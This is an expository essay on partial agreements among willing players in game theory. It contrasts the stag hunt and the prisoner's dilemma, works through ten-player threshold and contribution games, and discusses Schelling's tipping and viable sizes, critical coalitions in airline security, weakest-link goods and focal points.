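# Partial Coordination Among Willing Players When Others Can Still Defect

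## Two reasons to defect: fear and temptation

In game theory, partial coordination means that some players agree to act together while the rest have agreed to nothing. Examples include a fishing treaty that half the fishing nations have signed and a pledge by some of a shaky bank's depositors to keep their money in the bank. Anyone can still act against the agreement, including those who made it.

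The two examples differ in why anyone would defect. A depositor withdraws because she expects others to withdraw; if she were sure that they would stay, she would stay too. A nation overfishes because it gains by doing so, even when all the others keep to their quotas. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, both two-player games, separate these motives. How much an agreement among some of the players can achieve depends heavily on which game they are in.

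### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how good the outcome is to that player. An outcome can be a sum of money, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* points out that it can also be something like winning or feeling guilty, and only the players' valuation of it counts. So if breaking a promise makes a player feel bad, her payoff already includes that feeling, and it can't be counted again as an extra reason for her to keep her word.

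A player's best reply is the action that gives her the highest payoff, given what the others do. If one action is her best reply whatever the others do, it is her dominant choice. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the others' actions, so no player gains by changing hers alone. Several players may still all gain by changing together, and a partial agreement is an attempt to do so.

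### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare, without seeing the other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, sets the payoffs at 4 for a share of the stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting stag alone. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff of the hunter who chooses the row.

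| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter does best by matching the other. Hunting stag yields 4 rather than 3 if the other hunts stag, and hunting hare yields 3 rather than 0 if the other hunts hare. Neither action is therefore dominant, and there are two equilibria (leaving aside a third in which the hunters choose at random). Both hunt stag or both hunt hare, and both prefer the stag equilibrium.

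Hunters can still reasonably end up in the second equilibrium, where both hunt hare. Hunting hare guarantees 3, while hunting stag may yield nothing. A hunter who thinks her partner will hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from hunting stag, which is more than 3 only if p is above three quarters. If she has no idea what he will do and treats the two cases as equally likely, she expects 2 from hunting stag and should take the hare. (Game theorists call the hare equilibrium "risk-dominant" for this reason.) Taking the hare counts as defecting in this game. If her partner hunts stag, she gets 4 by joining him and only 3 by defecting, so she defects only because she fears that he will.

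The story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), where a party hunting a deer needs every man to stay at his post, and a man who sees a hare run past chases it. Rousseau was describing early people with almost no foresight. His hunter chases the hare because it is there and cares little that his companions lose the deer, so fear is not really his motive. The fearful hunter comes from the modern game, where a far-sighted player must decide what to do when she cannot rule out that her companions are like Rousseau's hunter.

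David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat is a closer precedent. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, he observes that they row by convention, although neither has promised the other anything. Each rows because he expects the other to row. Rowing alone is the worst outcome for the man who does it, because he spends his effort and the boat gets nowhere, so if the other man sits still, he does best to sit still too. Skyrms reads this as a stag hunt, and the reading fits. The example also shows that players can reach the good equilibrium without an agreement, provided that each expects the other to do his part.

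People in laboratory stag hunts often fail to coordinate on the stag. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier experiments in which 970 subjects played stag hunts with changing partners and without talking beforehand. The games had 18 versions with different payoffs. By the eighth round, nobody was hunting stag in two of the versions, while everyone was hunting stag in some sessions of other versions. Subjects hunted stag less often when they stood to lose more by hunting it alone, relative to what the pair stood to gain by hunting it together, as one would expect if fear was keeping them from the stag. The experiments also differed in design, and the paper traces some of the variation to that, so the sizes of the effects are less reliable than their direction.

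### The prisoner's dilemma

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who were working at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a rather different game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later supplied the story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If one confesses and the other keeps silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both keep silent, both get token sentences. Keeping silent is cooperating (with the other prisoner, that is, and not with the prosecutor) and confessing is defecting. Skyrms uses these payoffs:

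| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting is therefore dominant, and in the only equilibrium both players defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

The Stanford entry notes that the argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma requires only that each player know her own payoffs. A prisoner who learns for certain that her partner will keep silent still confesses, because she gains by it. In the stag hunt, a player who intends to defect changes her mind if she learns for certain that her partner will hunt stag. Defection in the stag hunt therefore comes from fear, which reassurance can remove, whereas in the dilemma it comes from temptation.

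The two games are very similar on paper, differing mainly in whether a player whose partner cooperates does better by defecting (3 against 2 in the dilemma) or by cooperating too (4 against 3 in the hunt). Some critics, among them the economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, have concluded that the dilemma is a poor model of the difficulties of cooperation, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in it and the "problem" therefore has no solution. They argue that people who manage to cooperate must have been playing a different game. This is logically correct, but it leaves open how often people face a dilemma and whether they can change the game, which is one purpose of agreements.

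Real cases can involve both motives. In *Of the origin of government*, Hume writes that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they own in common, since each can easily know the other's mind and sees that the whole project fails if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people, he says, could not do it. Skyrms quotes the passage up to this point and treats it as a many-person stag hunt, in which the difficulty is that each person has to trust so many others. The rest of Hume's sentence gives two reasons why the larger group would fail. It is hard for a thousand people to agree on so complicated a plan, and harder still to carry it out when each looks for a pretext to leave the expense to the rest. The second reason is temptation. In a group that large, one person can shirk without wrecking the project, so temptation is added to the fear that others will defect.

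A prisoner's dilemma can also become a stag hunt when it is repeated, and this is the main use Skyrms makes of the two games. Suppose that after every round there is a probability of 0.6 that another follows, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Suppose also that each player must either defect in every round or be a retaliator, who cooperates until the other defects and defects from then on. Two retaliators get 2 each per round, or 5 each in all. A constant defector who meets a retaliator gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later one, for a total of 4.5, while the retaliator gets 1.5. Two constant defectors get 2.5 each. The best reply to a constant defector is still to defect, but the best reply to a retaliator is now to retaliate, since 5 beats 4.5, and this makes the repeated game a stag hunt. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, an earlier version of the argument, notes that the repeated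 game remains a dilemma if the chance of another round is below one half.

Skyrms finds the same change in a biological model by John Maynard Smith. Pairs of mice settle in haystacks, play the prisoner's dilemma there and have offspring in proportion to their payoffs. If the haystacks last for two generations, two cooperating founders leave four descendants each and two defectors leave one each. When a cooperator is paired with a defector, the cooperator leaves none and the defector leaves three. Over two generations, the founders are therefore playing a stag hunt, although each encounter is a prisoner's dilemma.

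Skyrms cautions that repetition only replaces the problem of cooperation with another problem, since a player who expects to meet constant defectors should still defect. For people who are all hunting hare to begin hunting stag, each must change what they believe about the others. Skyrms remarks that game theory based on rational choice, as usually conceived, doesn't explain how or why this change would happen. An agreement among some of the players is one possible explanation.

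### Complements, substitutes and binding promises

Economists call actions strategic complements if other people's joining makes joining more attractive to a player, and strategic substitutes if it makes joining less attractive. Here, attractiveness means her payoff from joining minus her payoff from defecting, not how well off she is overall. In the stag hunt this difference is −3 when the other player hunts hare and +1 when he hunts stag, so the actions are complements. An example of substitutes is volunteering for a job that needs ten people and benefits everybody. Once ten have come forward, an eleventh has no reason to volunteer because her help would add nothing.

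With the payoffs above, the actions in the prisoner's dilemma are neither complements nor substitutes. They can look like substitutes because players benefit from others' cooperation even when they defect. But a partner's cooperation raises a player's payoff by 2 whether she cooperates or defects, so her incentive to defect stays the same: she gets 1 less by cooperating, whatever her partner does.

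The other distinction is whether agreements are binding. Game theorists call a game "non-cooperative" if the players cannot make binding agreements, even if they end up cooperating. A commitment is binding if the player can no longer break it, or if breaking it would lose her more than she would gain. In the dilemma above, defecting gains a player exactly 1, so a fine of 2 would bind her. An agreement without such a penalty leaves the payoffs unchanged and can only change what the players expect of one another. That may be enough for cooperation in a stag hunt if they believe the agreement will be kept, but it doesn't by itself change any player's best reply in a dilemma.

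With two players, the smallest partial agreement is a commitment by one of them. If one hunter binds herself to hunt stag and the other knows it, his best reply is to hunt stag too, and both get 4, although he promised nothing. If one prisoner binds herself to keep silent and the other knows it, his best reply is to confess. He then gets 3 and she gets 0, which is less than the 1 she would have had if neither had committed. Most of the interesting questions, however, are about agreements that bind more than one player but not all of them, and these need at least three players.

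### Two games for ten players

The rest of the analysis uses two larger games, one where the reason to defect is fear and one where it is temptation. In each game, ten players choose at the same time whether to join or defect.

In the threshold game, joining pays 10 if at least six players join in all, and 0 otherwise. Defecting always pays 6. One can picture a new technology that works only with six users or more, and an old one that works regardless. The payoffs of any one player depend on how many of the other nine join:

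| Others who join | Payoff if she joins | Payoff if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 to 9 | 10 | 6 |

The only equilibria, again leaving aside random choices, are for everyone to join or for everyone to defect. If everyone joins, each player gets 10, and anyone who left would drop to 6. If everyone defects, each gets 6, and anyone who joined alone would drop to 0. With six to nine players joining, those outside would gain by coming in, and with one to five, those who have joined would gain by leaving. The actions are complements, and the whole change in incentive comes when the number of others who join goes from four to five. If an attempt fails with five players joining, those five get nothing and the ten together collect 30, half of the 60 they would have had if nobody had joined.

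In the contribution game, each player who joins pays 8 and by doing so gives 3 to every player, herself included. Defecting costs nothing. If k of the others join, a player gets 3k − 5 by joining and 3k by defecting:

| Others who join | Payoff if she joins | Payoff if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 13 | 18 |
| 9 | 22 | 27 |

The second column of payoffs is always 5 above the first, so defecting is dominant. In the only equilibrium, all defect and get 0, although each would get 22 if all joined. Every player who joins loses 5 on balance and gives the other nine 27 between them, which raises the total by 22. The game is a version of what experimenters call the public goods game, and it meets the three conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts from a 1992 definition of the many-person dilemma: everyone's payoff rises with the number who cooperate,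 defecting is always strictly better for the individual, and every extra cooperator raises the total payoff.

The constant gap of 5 in the contribution game is a simplification that makes temptation the same at every group size. Geoffrey Brennan and Michael Brooks have argued that in realistic cases each further unit of a public good is worth less than the one before, so the incentive to defect grows as more people contribute. The actions would then be substitutes, and a partial agreement would be harder to expand because each new member would weaken the next one's reason to enter.

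When exactly six players join, each of them gets 10 in either game. In the threshold game, the four who defect get 6 each and would like to change places with those who joined. In the contribution game, the defectors get 18 each, so they would not want to change places.

Some of the ten players, the insiders, agree to join. The outsiders are free to join or defect, and the insiders can also defect unless the agreement binds them. The question is how much such an agreement adds to what an insider gets, what an outsider gets, and the total, and how this depends on the number of insiders, the game, and whether the agreement binds. The baseline is what the players would get without an agreement. In the contribution game, everyone would defect and get 0. In the threshold game, the players may already be getting 10 each or may be stuck at 6, so the same agreement among the same people can add nothing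 in the first case and a total of 40 in the second.

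## How large a willing group must be

An agreement may aim to benefit its members, to bring in everyone else, or to last, and each aim requires a different number of members. The viable size is the smallest group whose members gain by joining even if nobody else does. The tipping size is the smallest group whose binding commitment to join makes joining the best choice for everyone else. A stable size is one at which no insider gains by leaving and no outsider gains by entering. People use "critical mass" for any of these, which is confusing because a group can reach one and miss another.

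In the threshold game the viable size is 6, since members get 10 each in a group of six and nothing in a smaller one. The tipping size is 5, because once five players have bound themselves, an outsider who joins becomes the sixth member and gets 10 instead of 6, whatever the other outsiders do. With only four bound, an outsider would need another to join too, so her best choice would depend on what she expected the others to do. Five players can therefore bring in everyone else, but they get nothing unless at least one outsider joins.

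In the contribution game, each member of a group of m gets 3m − 8 if nobody else joins. A single player gets −5, two players get −2 each and three get 1 each, so the viable size is 3. The game has no tipping size because defecting is dominant.

### Gains for insiders, for outsiders and in total

An agreement's viability depends on whether insiders get more than they would with no agreement, and its stability depends on whether any of them would get more by leaving. In the contribution game, an insider in a group of three gets 1. She would get 0 with no agreement and 6 if she left while the other two kept to the agreement, so she gains from the agreement but would gain more by leaving.

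The table shows how much an agreement adds to the players' payoffs, assuming that everyone would defect without it and that, with it, the insiders would join and the outsiders would all defect.

| Insiders | Threshold game: each insider | Each outsider | All ten | Contribution game: each insider | Each outsider | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 0 | −6 | −5 | +3 | +22 |
| 3 | −6 | 0 | −18 | +1 | +9 | +66 |
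| 5 | −6 | 0 | −30 | +7 | +15 | +110 |
| 6 | +4 | 0 | +24 | +10 | +18 | +132 |
| 9 | +4 | 0 | +36 | +19 | +27 | +198 |
| 10 | +4 | – | +40 | +22 | – | +220 |

A group below the viable size hurts its own members in both games. In the contribution game it still benefits everyone else and raises the total, but in the threshold game it helps nobody. The loss of 30 with five insiders assumes that the outsiders ignore their own interest. If they respond to the commitment, all ten join and the total rises by 40.

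### Schelling's two curves

The word "viable" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), he studied choices between two actions where each person's payoff depends on how many others choose each action. His first example is a hockey player who told *Newsweek* that it was foolish to play without a helmet, and that he went without one because the other players did. Schelling assumes that everyone has the same payoffs and that it makes no difference which people join.

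A game of this kind can be plotted on one chart, with the number of others who join on the horizontal axis and a player's payoff on the vertical axis. One curve shows the payoff from joining and the other the payoff from defecting. For any number of others who join, the player's best reply is the choice with the higher curve. In the contribution game, the curves are parallel straight lines, with the defecting line on top. In the threshold game, the defecting line is flat, and the joining line is below it when up to four others join, then jumps above it.

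Schelling uses the chart to extend the prisoner's dilemma to many people. He defines a uniform many-person dilemma by four conditions:

1. All the players have the same two choices and the same payoffs.
2. One choice is dominant, and it is the same one for everybody.
3. Whichever choice a player makes, she is better off the more of the others make the dominated choice, which here means joining.
4. There is a number k, greater than 1, such that if k or more players join and the rest do not, those who join are better off than if everyone had defected. If fewer than k join, they are not.

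The contribution game meets all four conditions, and its k is 3. On the chart, a horizontal line from the left end of the defecting curve marks what everyone gets when nobody joins, and k is read from the point where the joining curve rises above this line. In the contribution game, that happens by the time two others have joined, which makes a group of three, counting the player.

If k equals the whole population, only an agreement that includes everybody is worth making. If k is smaller, a partial agreement can still be worthwhile, and Schelling describes its members as gaining while "resentful of the free riders". In the contribution game, three insiders get 1 each while the seven outsiders get 9 each. If the insiders disbanded out of resentment, they would each get 0.

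In both ten-player games the total is highest when everyone joins, but his definition doesn't require this. He mentions vaccination as a possible exception, since the last few vaccinations carry some risk and add little protection. The total can even be highest when fewer than k people join. Suppose that, in a large population, each defector gets 6x and each joiner gets 1.2x − 1, where x is the fraction who join. The average payoff is highest, at about 1.3, when just over half of the people join, but each joiner then loses about 0.4. Joiners break even only when five sixths of the population have joined, and by then the average has fallen to about 0.8. Unless the defectors compensate the joiners, a voluntary group therefore has to be larger than the most efficient size to be viable.

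Schelling concludes that a group can also be too large, because a coalition well above k may leave the remaining players with no reason to organise. Suppose seven players in the contribution game have bound themselves to join. No outsider will join alone, but the remaining three could gain by agreeing to join together, since each would get 22 instead of 21. If the first group has eight members, the remaining two have no reason to make such an agreement, since each would get 22 by joining together and 24 by defecting. In a dilemma, a committed group may therefore induce outsiders to join as a second organised group, but not one by one.

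### When the curves cross

Tipping requires the joining curve to start below the defecting curve and cross it. Everyone defecting and everyone joining are then both equilibria, and a large enough group can move the rest from the first to the second. In the threshold game, which is of this type, outsiders get 6 however many join. The joining curve therefore passes what outsiders get now at the same point as it passes what they would get if nobody joined. This makes the tipping size one less than the viable size, because the outsider who responds becomes the last member needed. The same holds throughout the class of games in Chen and Deb (2016), *To Join or Not to Join*, where staying out has a fixed payoff and joining beats it once a given number have joined. In these games, the gain from joining can shrink again above that number, as when the supporters of a winning party share a fixed prize.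 The insiders would then prefer the group to stop growing at the viable size.

If outsiders benefit when others join, the tipping size can be well above the viable size. Suppose we change the contribution game so that each contribution is worth 4 to every player who has joined, including the contributor, and still 3 to every player who has not. Three members now get 4 each if no one else joins, so the viable size is still 3. Four members get 8 each while the outsiders get 12, and any one of the four would get 9 by leaving. An outsider does better by joining only once five others have joined, when she would get 16 instead of 15. A group of three or four is therefore viable but cannot tip the others, and its members have the same reason to resent free riders as in a dilemma.

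Schelling uses such cases to argue that the dilemma is less special than its reputation suggests. If the changed game had only four players, nobody could see five others join, so defecting would be dominant and the game would be a many-person dilemma with k equal to 3. He calls the dilemma a "truncated" version of the game with two equilibria, with too few people to reach the point where joining is better. More players would not always help, because the two lines in the original contribution game are parallel and would not cross even with a thousand players.

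### Members, shares and holdouts

Schelling asks whether the quantity that matters is k itself, k as a share of the population n, or the number left outside, n − k. For a fixed population, the three measures are equivalent. The choice between them matters when the population differs from case to case or grows.

His example for k is a lighthouse. If the light's value to each shipowner doesn't depend on how many others use it, a group can break even once it has enough members sharing the cost, regardless of the number of free riders. The same is true of the contribution game, where three contributors among a thousand players would still get 1 each, while the other 997 would get 9 each.

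In whaling, by contrast, those who limit their catch gain only if enough whales survive, which depends on how many others hunt without limit. If enough others do, whalers cannot gain by restraint, however many of them practice it. Counting signatories is therefore not enough to judge a whaling or fishing agreement. Thirty might be plenty if five nations stay out, but useless if a hundred do or if the agreement's success attracts new boats.

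The share k/n is the right measure when the benefit depends on how common an action is, for instance on the fraction of ships that carry a particular piece of emergency equipment. In the threshold game, the right measure is k, because the technology needs six users regardless of the population's size. If it needed six tenths of all potential users, a population of a hundred would need sixty.

Schelling also describes a case in which k grows faster than the population. A harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels are operating, and shipowners can agree to operate only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 must agree, so that 30 of their vessels operate at once and the other ten owners bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all 120 must agree, so adding 20 owners raises k by 30.

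### Critical coalitions

Schelling's players are all alike. If they differ, it matters which of them commit. Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther came to this problem through airline security. In their account, the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started on a different airline in Malta, then passed through Frankfurt and London uninspected because each airport assumed that someone had inspected it at the start. An airline that screens its own bags is still exposed to a bomb in a bag transferred from another airline.

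*Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) sorts such problems into three classes. In the first, protection is partial, as with the airlines. Investing removes the danger a player creates for herself and others, but not the danger others create for her. In the second, protection is complete, as with a perfect vaccine, which stops a person from catching the disease or passing it on. In the third, others can profit from an investment without paying for it, as when research results leak to competitors.

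Tipping is possible only when protection is partial. Suppose an airline's own bags destroy its plane with probability p, the loss would be L, and the expected loss from other airlines' bags is q. Screening its own bags then saves the airline p(L − q). The formula subtracts q because a plane can be destroyed only once, so screening is wasted if a transferred bag blows the plane up anyway. As other airlines begin to screen, q falls and the saving rises, which makes the airlines' screening decisions complements. If two bombs did twice the damage of one, the saving would be pL regardless of what the others did, and Heal and Kunreuther show that no group could then tip the rest.

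With vaccines and leaky research the actions are substitutes. The more people have had the vaccine, the less likely an unvaccinated person is to meet an infected one. Kaminski (2015), in *Schelling Games, Kuran Dominos and Electoral Coalitions*, draws this with Schelling's two curves. As more people get vaccinated, the payoff from vaccination stays flat, while the payoff from going without starts below it and ends above it, so people have reason to get vaccinated until the curves cross, but not after. Someone who won't join when nobody else has joined will be even less willing once others have. Heal and Kunreuther say these classes have only one equilibrium, which is slightly too strong. In their own two-person example, at middling costs, either person could be the one who gets vaccinated, so there are two equilibria. But everyone investing and nobody investing cannot both be equilibria.

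They call a set of players a critical coalition if its decision to invest makes investing the best choice for all the others. The smallest such set corresponds to the tipping size. Their example has three airlines, with made-up numbers and a loss of 1,000 if a plane is destroyed. Bags from airline 1 have a 0.1 chance of destroying any given airline's plane, as do bags from airline 2. Bags from airline 3 have a 0.2 chance of destroying its own plane and a 0.3 chance of destroying each of the others. Screening costs 85 for airlines 1 and 2 and 200 for airline 3. If nobody screens, screening would save airline 1 or 2 only 63 and airline 3 only 162, so nobody starts. If airline 3 screens, the saving to each of the other two rises to at least 90 and both follow, so airline 3 is a critical coalition by itself. Airline 3 also gains, because it pays 200 instead of facing an expected loss of 352.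 Airlines 1 and 2 gain more, since each pays 85 instead of facing an expected loss of 433, and they could afford to pay airline 3 to begin.

Heal and Kunreuther also claim that the smallest critical coalition is the cheapest one to persuade, and they repeat the claim in *Modeling Interdependent Risks* (2007). They take the price of persuading a player to be her cost of investing minus what she would save by investing when nobody else does. They argue that the cheapest coalition cannot contain anyone it doesn't need, because dropping her would save money. This is true, but it doesn't prove that the cheapest coalition has the fewest members. A larger coalition may need every one of its members and still cost less if they are cheap enough to persuade.

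A small change to their example shows this. If screening costs 80 for airlines 1 and 2 and 199 for airline 3, airline 3 can still tip the other two, and persuading it costs 199 − 162 = 37. But airlines 1 and 2 can now tip airline 3, though only together, because screening saves it 200 once both of them screen. Persuading them costs 17 each, or 34 in total, which is less than persuading airline 3 alone.

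The claim is right when players are identical. In the threshold game, a player who expects to join alone gives up 6 by joining, so she must be paid 6 to do it. The gain once everyone joins is 40, so it is worth paying the five players in the tipping group, which costs 30, but not all ten, which would cost 60.

A later paper by Heal and Kunreuther (2010) has a ten-player game with the same tipping size. A player who stays put gets 4, and a player who switches gets the number of others who have switched, so once five players are committed to switching, the rest do best by switching too. The payoff from switching rises gradually, which shows that tipping doesn't require a sudden jump like the one in the threshold game.

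In another of their examples, the first player gets 0.91 from staying put, the second twice that, and so on up to 9.1 for the tenth. As before, a player who switches gets the number of others who have switched. If player 10 commits to switching, player 1 follows, then player 2, and eventually everyone. No other single player can bring this about. All ten have the same influence on the others' payoffs, but player 10 is the only one who would never follow, since she gets 9 when everyone switches and 9.1 by staying put. Because she would lose by committing, somebody would have to pay or compel her to do it.

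### Sums, weakest links and best shots

In the contribution game, the benefits of individual contributions add up. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that efforts can combine in other ways. His *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) writes the weakest-link case as a minimum, so everyone gets the level of the good that the smallest contributor provides. A sea wall is like this if each resident maintains the stretch along her own land. In the best-shot case, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for the same cure and one success is enough for all.

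The table shows how much depends on the way efforts combine. Every row uses the contribution game's cost of 8 and its benefit of 30 to each player when all ten join. The middle columns show the benefit to each player, before costs, for different numbers of joiners. The last row is a good that benefits everyone once six players contribute.

| How efforts combine | 1 joins | 5 join | 6 join | 9 join | 10 join | Viable size |
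|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 15 | 18 | 27 | 30 | 3 |
| Weakest link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Best shot | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Threshold of six | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 6 |

When a group of nine contribute 8 each, they provide nine tenths of the full benefit under a sum. Under a weakest link they provide none of it, and their combined contribution of 72 is wasted. Under best shot, one member alone could have provided the same benefit, so eight of the nine contributions are wasted. With a threshold of six, three are wasted.

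The tenth player's willingness to join also depends on how contributions combine. Under a sum, she defects, and the group does nearly as well without her. She has the most reason to join under a weakest link, because the group is worth nothing without her. She gets 22 by joining and 0 by defecting, so she will join if the other nine have committed. If only eight have committed, the last two players are in a stag hunt, where each wants to join if the other does but would lose 8 by joining alone.

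Under best shot, a player who expects nobody else to act will act herself and get 22. The players can therefore do well without any agreement, but each would rather somebody else did the work. An agreement is useful mainly for settling who acts.

In this table, reaching the threshold benefits everyone, including players who don't join. Once five players have committed, the group needs one more, and each outsider would prefer that it be someone else, because she gets 22 if she is the sixth and 30 if another outsider is. The five committed players can expect to draw in at most one more. In the threshold game they draw in all five outsiders, because nobody there can have the benefit without joining.

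Many real cases lie between these types. Hirshleifer represents those between the sum and the weakest link by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smaller ones more weight. Equal weights give a sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest contribution gives a weakest link. If each weight is half the one before, nine joiners out of ten produce about half of what all ten would, and five produce about 3 per cent. A partial group can therefore lose most of its value even when the result does not depend entirely on the smallest contribution.

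Hirshleifer expected people to free-ride least when a public good depends on the weakest link and most when it depends on the best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested both cases along with goods that depend on the sum of contributions, and report that the results strongly confirmed this prediction. But their subjects moved in sequence, so the first to contribute to a weakest-link good could count on a sensible successor to match her. This removes much of the fear that others won't contribute, the same fear that makes a stag hunt difficult. The experiment is good evidence about the temptation to free-ride, but it doesn't show that ten people choosing at the same time would sustain a weakest-link good.

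## How an agreement among some changes what everyone expects

Suppose only four players in the threshold game have bound themselves to join, one short of the tipping size. Each outsider's best choice then depends on what she expects the other five outsiders to do. If the four have only promised to join, she also has to predict whether they will.

### Focal points and conventions

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling considered two people who want to make the same choice but can't talk. Several options may suit them equally well, so asking which is best doesn't help. Schelling asked a group of people, many from New Haven, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two hadn't arranged a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon stands out, and each person can expect the other to see that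 it does, even though it is no better for meeting than twenty to twelve. Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, a clue to "what the other expects him to be expected to do".

A focal point need not be anyone's favourite. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, asked some subjects to pick an item and others to try to pick the same item as a partner. The two groups answered some questions differently, as Schelling's account predicts. For instance, someone just picking a number may name a favourite, but someone who has to match a partner does better with 1, because it is the first.

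Later experimenters added a third task, in which subjects guess what somebody else picked. *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) describes a 2010 study by Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden that used this task in two countries. Dutch subjects saw a list with Mannheim and four capital cities. When they guessed what another person had picked, 17 per cent named Mannheim, but when they had to match a partner, 44 per cent did, because it was the odd one out. English subjects saw Calais and four capitals, and 61 per cent chose Paris when trying to match, which was also the most common guess. Both groups did fairly well, but they used different rules, so a Dutch subject paired with an English one might well have failed to match.

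The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of social convention on Schelling's idea in *Convention* (1969). He defines a convention as a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation. People conform to it because they expect the others to conform and prefer to do so if the others do, although a different regularity would have worked too. In one of his examples, a telephone call gets cut off, and one person should ring back while the other waits. If the custom is that the original caller rings back, both have reason to follow it. Lewis says that people can come to expect the same thing through agreement, salience (one option stands out) or precedent.

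He also requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a thing, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose each of the six outsiders in the threshold game gets a private letter about the four players who have bound themselves. All six now know about the commitment, but an outsider who thinks that only she got a letter has no reason to expect the others to join, so she defects. Telling her that the others got letters too may not help, because she may think that each of them believes he was the only one. An announcement in front of all ten players removes these doubts, since everyone can see everyone else hearing it. Lewis used an agreement to explain how common knowledge arises. Two people have to break off a conversation, and one says he will return to the same place the next day. This gives each of them reason to expect him there and to think that the other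 expects it.

If five players were bound, private letters would be enough, because an outsider would then do best by joining, no matter what the others know or do. Common knowledge matters when the committed group is smaller than the tipping size, or when the agreement doesn't bind its members.

### Why a public agreement might be focal

When four players have bound themselves, the outsiders still have two equilibria, one in which all six join and one in which all six defect. The argument that a public agreement leads them to the first has four premises:

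1. Every player sees the agreement, and sees that the others see it.
2. The outsiders read it as a forecast of what the insiders will do.
3. The outsiders want to match, meaning that each would rather join than defect if enough others join.
4. Each outsider expects the other outsiders to reason as she does.

An outsider for whom all this holds expects the insiders to join. She sees that the agreement has made joining the option that stands out and expects the other outsiders to see this too. She therefore expects them to join, and so she joins as well. The agreement doesn't have to change anyone's payoff, so in principle even two or three players could start the process. But the outsiders are only likely to join, not certain to. If they somehow came to expect one another to defect, defecting would still be their best choice, however public the agreement was.

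If five players in the threshold game secretly bind themselves to join, the outsiders have no reason to change what they were doing. If they were defecting, they keep defecting and the five get nothing. A secret pact therefore needs six members to be worth anything, one more than a public pact. In the contribution game, secrecy makes no difference because the outsiders defect whether or not they know about the pact, and three insiders get 1 each either way.

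A pact can fail because nobody believes in it, even if its members meant to keep it. Suppose six players promise to join, but nothing binds them. If only the outsiders doubt the promise, the six can still reach the threshold by themselves. But if each insider also doubts the other five, she defects to be sure of a payoff of 6, which confirms the doubts. Five insiders cannot reach the threshold alone, so the outsiders' doubts are enough to make the pact fail. Whether players should believe an unenforced promise depends on what the people making it would gain by breaking it.

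Defecting is dominant in the contribution game, so each outsider will defect even if all ten players see an agreement among three of them and believe it completely. The agreement can't serve as a focal point, because focal points help players choose among equilibria and this game has only one. The only expectation it changes for the outsiders is how much they will receive.

### Rival agreements and unequal payoffs

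The outsiders may also face two competing agreements. Suppose two new technologies, A and B, each give every user 10 if they have at least six users and 0 otherwise, while the old technology still gives 6. Four players have bound themselves to A and four to B. If the two outsiders both choose A, or both choose B, that technology has the six users it needs. If they split, each technology has five users and all ten players get nothing. An outsider who can't tell whether the other would choose A or B expects at most 5 from either, so she does better to keep the old technology. If both outsiders keep it, they get 6 each and the eight insiders get nothing. The total is 12, compared with 60 if there had been no agreements and 100 if all eight insiders had signed the same one.

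Laboratory subjects have a similar difficulty when several options stand out. Gneezy and Rottenstreich gave each subject three shuffled cards and paid $5 if she and an unseen partner chose the same one. When the cards named the Chinese city of Tianjin and two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, 64 per cent of subjects chose Tianjin. When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22 per cent chose Tianjin, and the rest split almost evenly between the two presidents. Two subjects drawn at random would then have matched about a third of the time, roughly as often as if they had picked cards blindly. Subjects could still see that Tianjin was different, since 80 per cent of those asked to pick the odd one out chose it. But with two famous names in front of them, most people didn't use that difference to coordinate. Outsiders who face two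 well-known pacts might likewise overlook a third option that would suit everyone.

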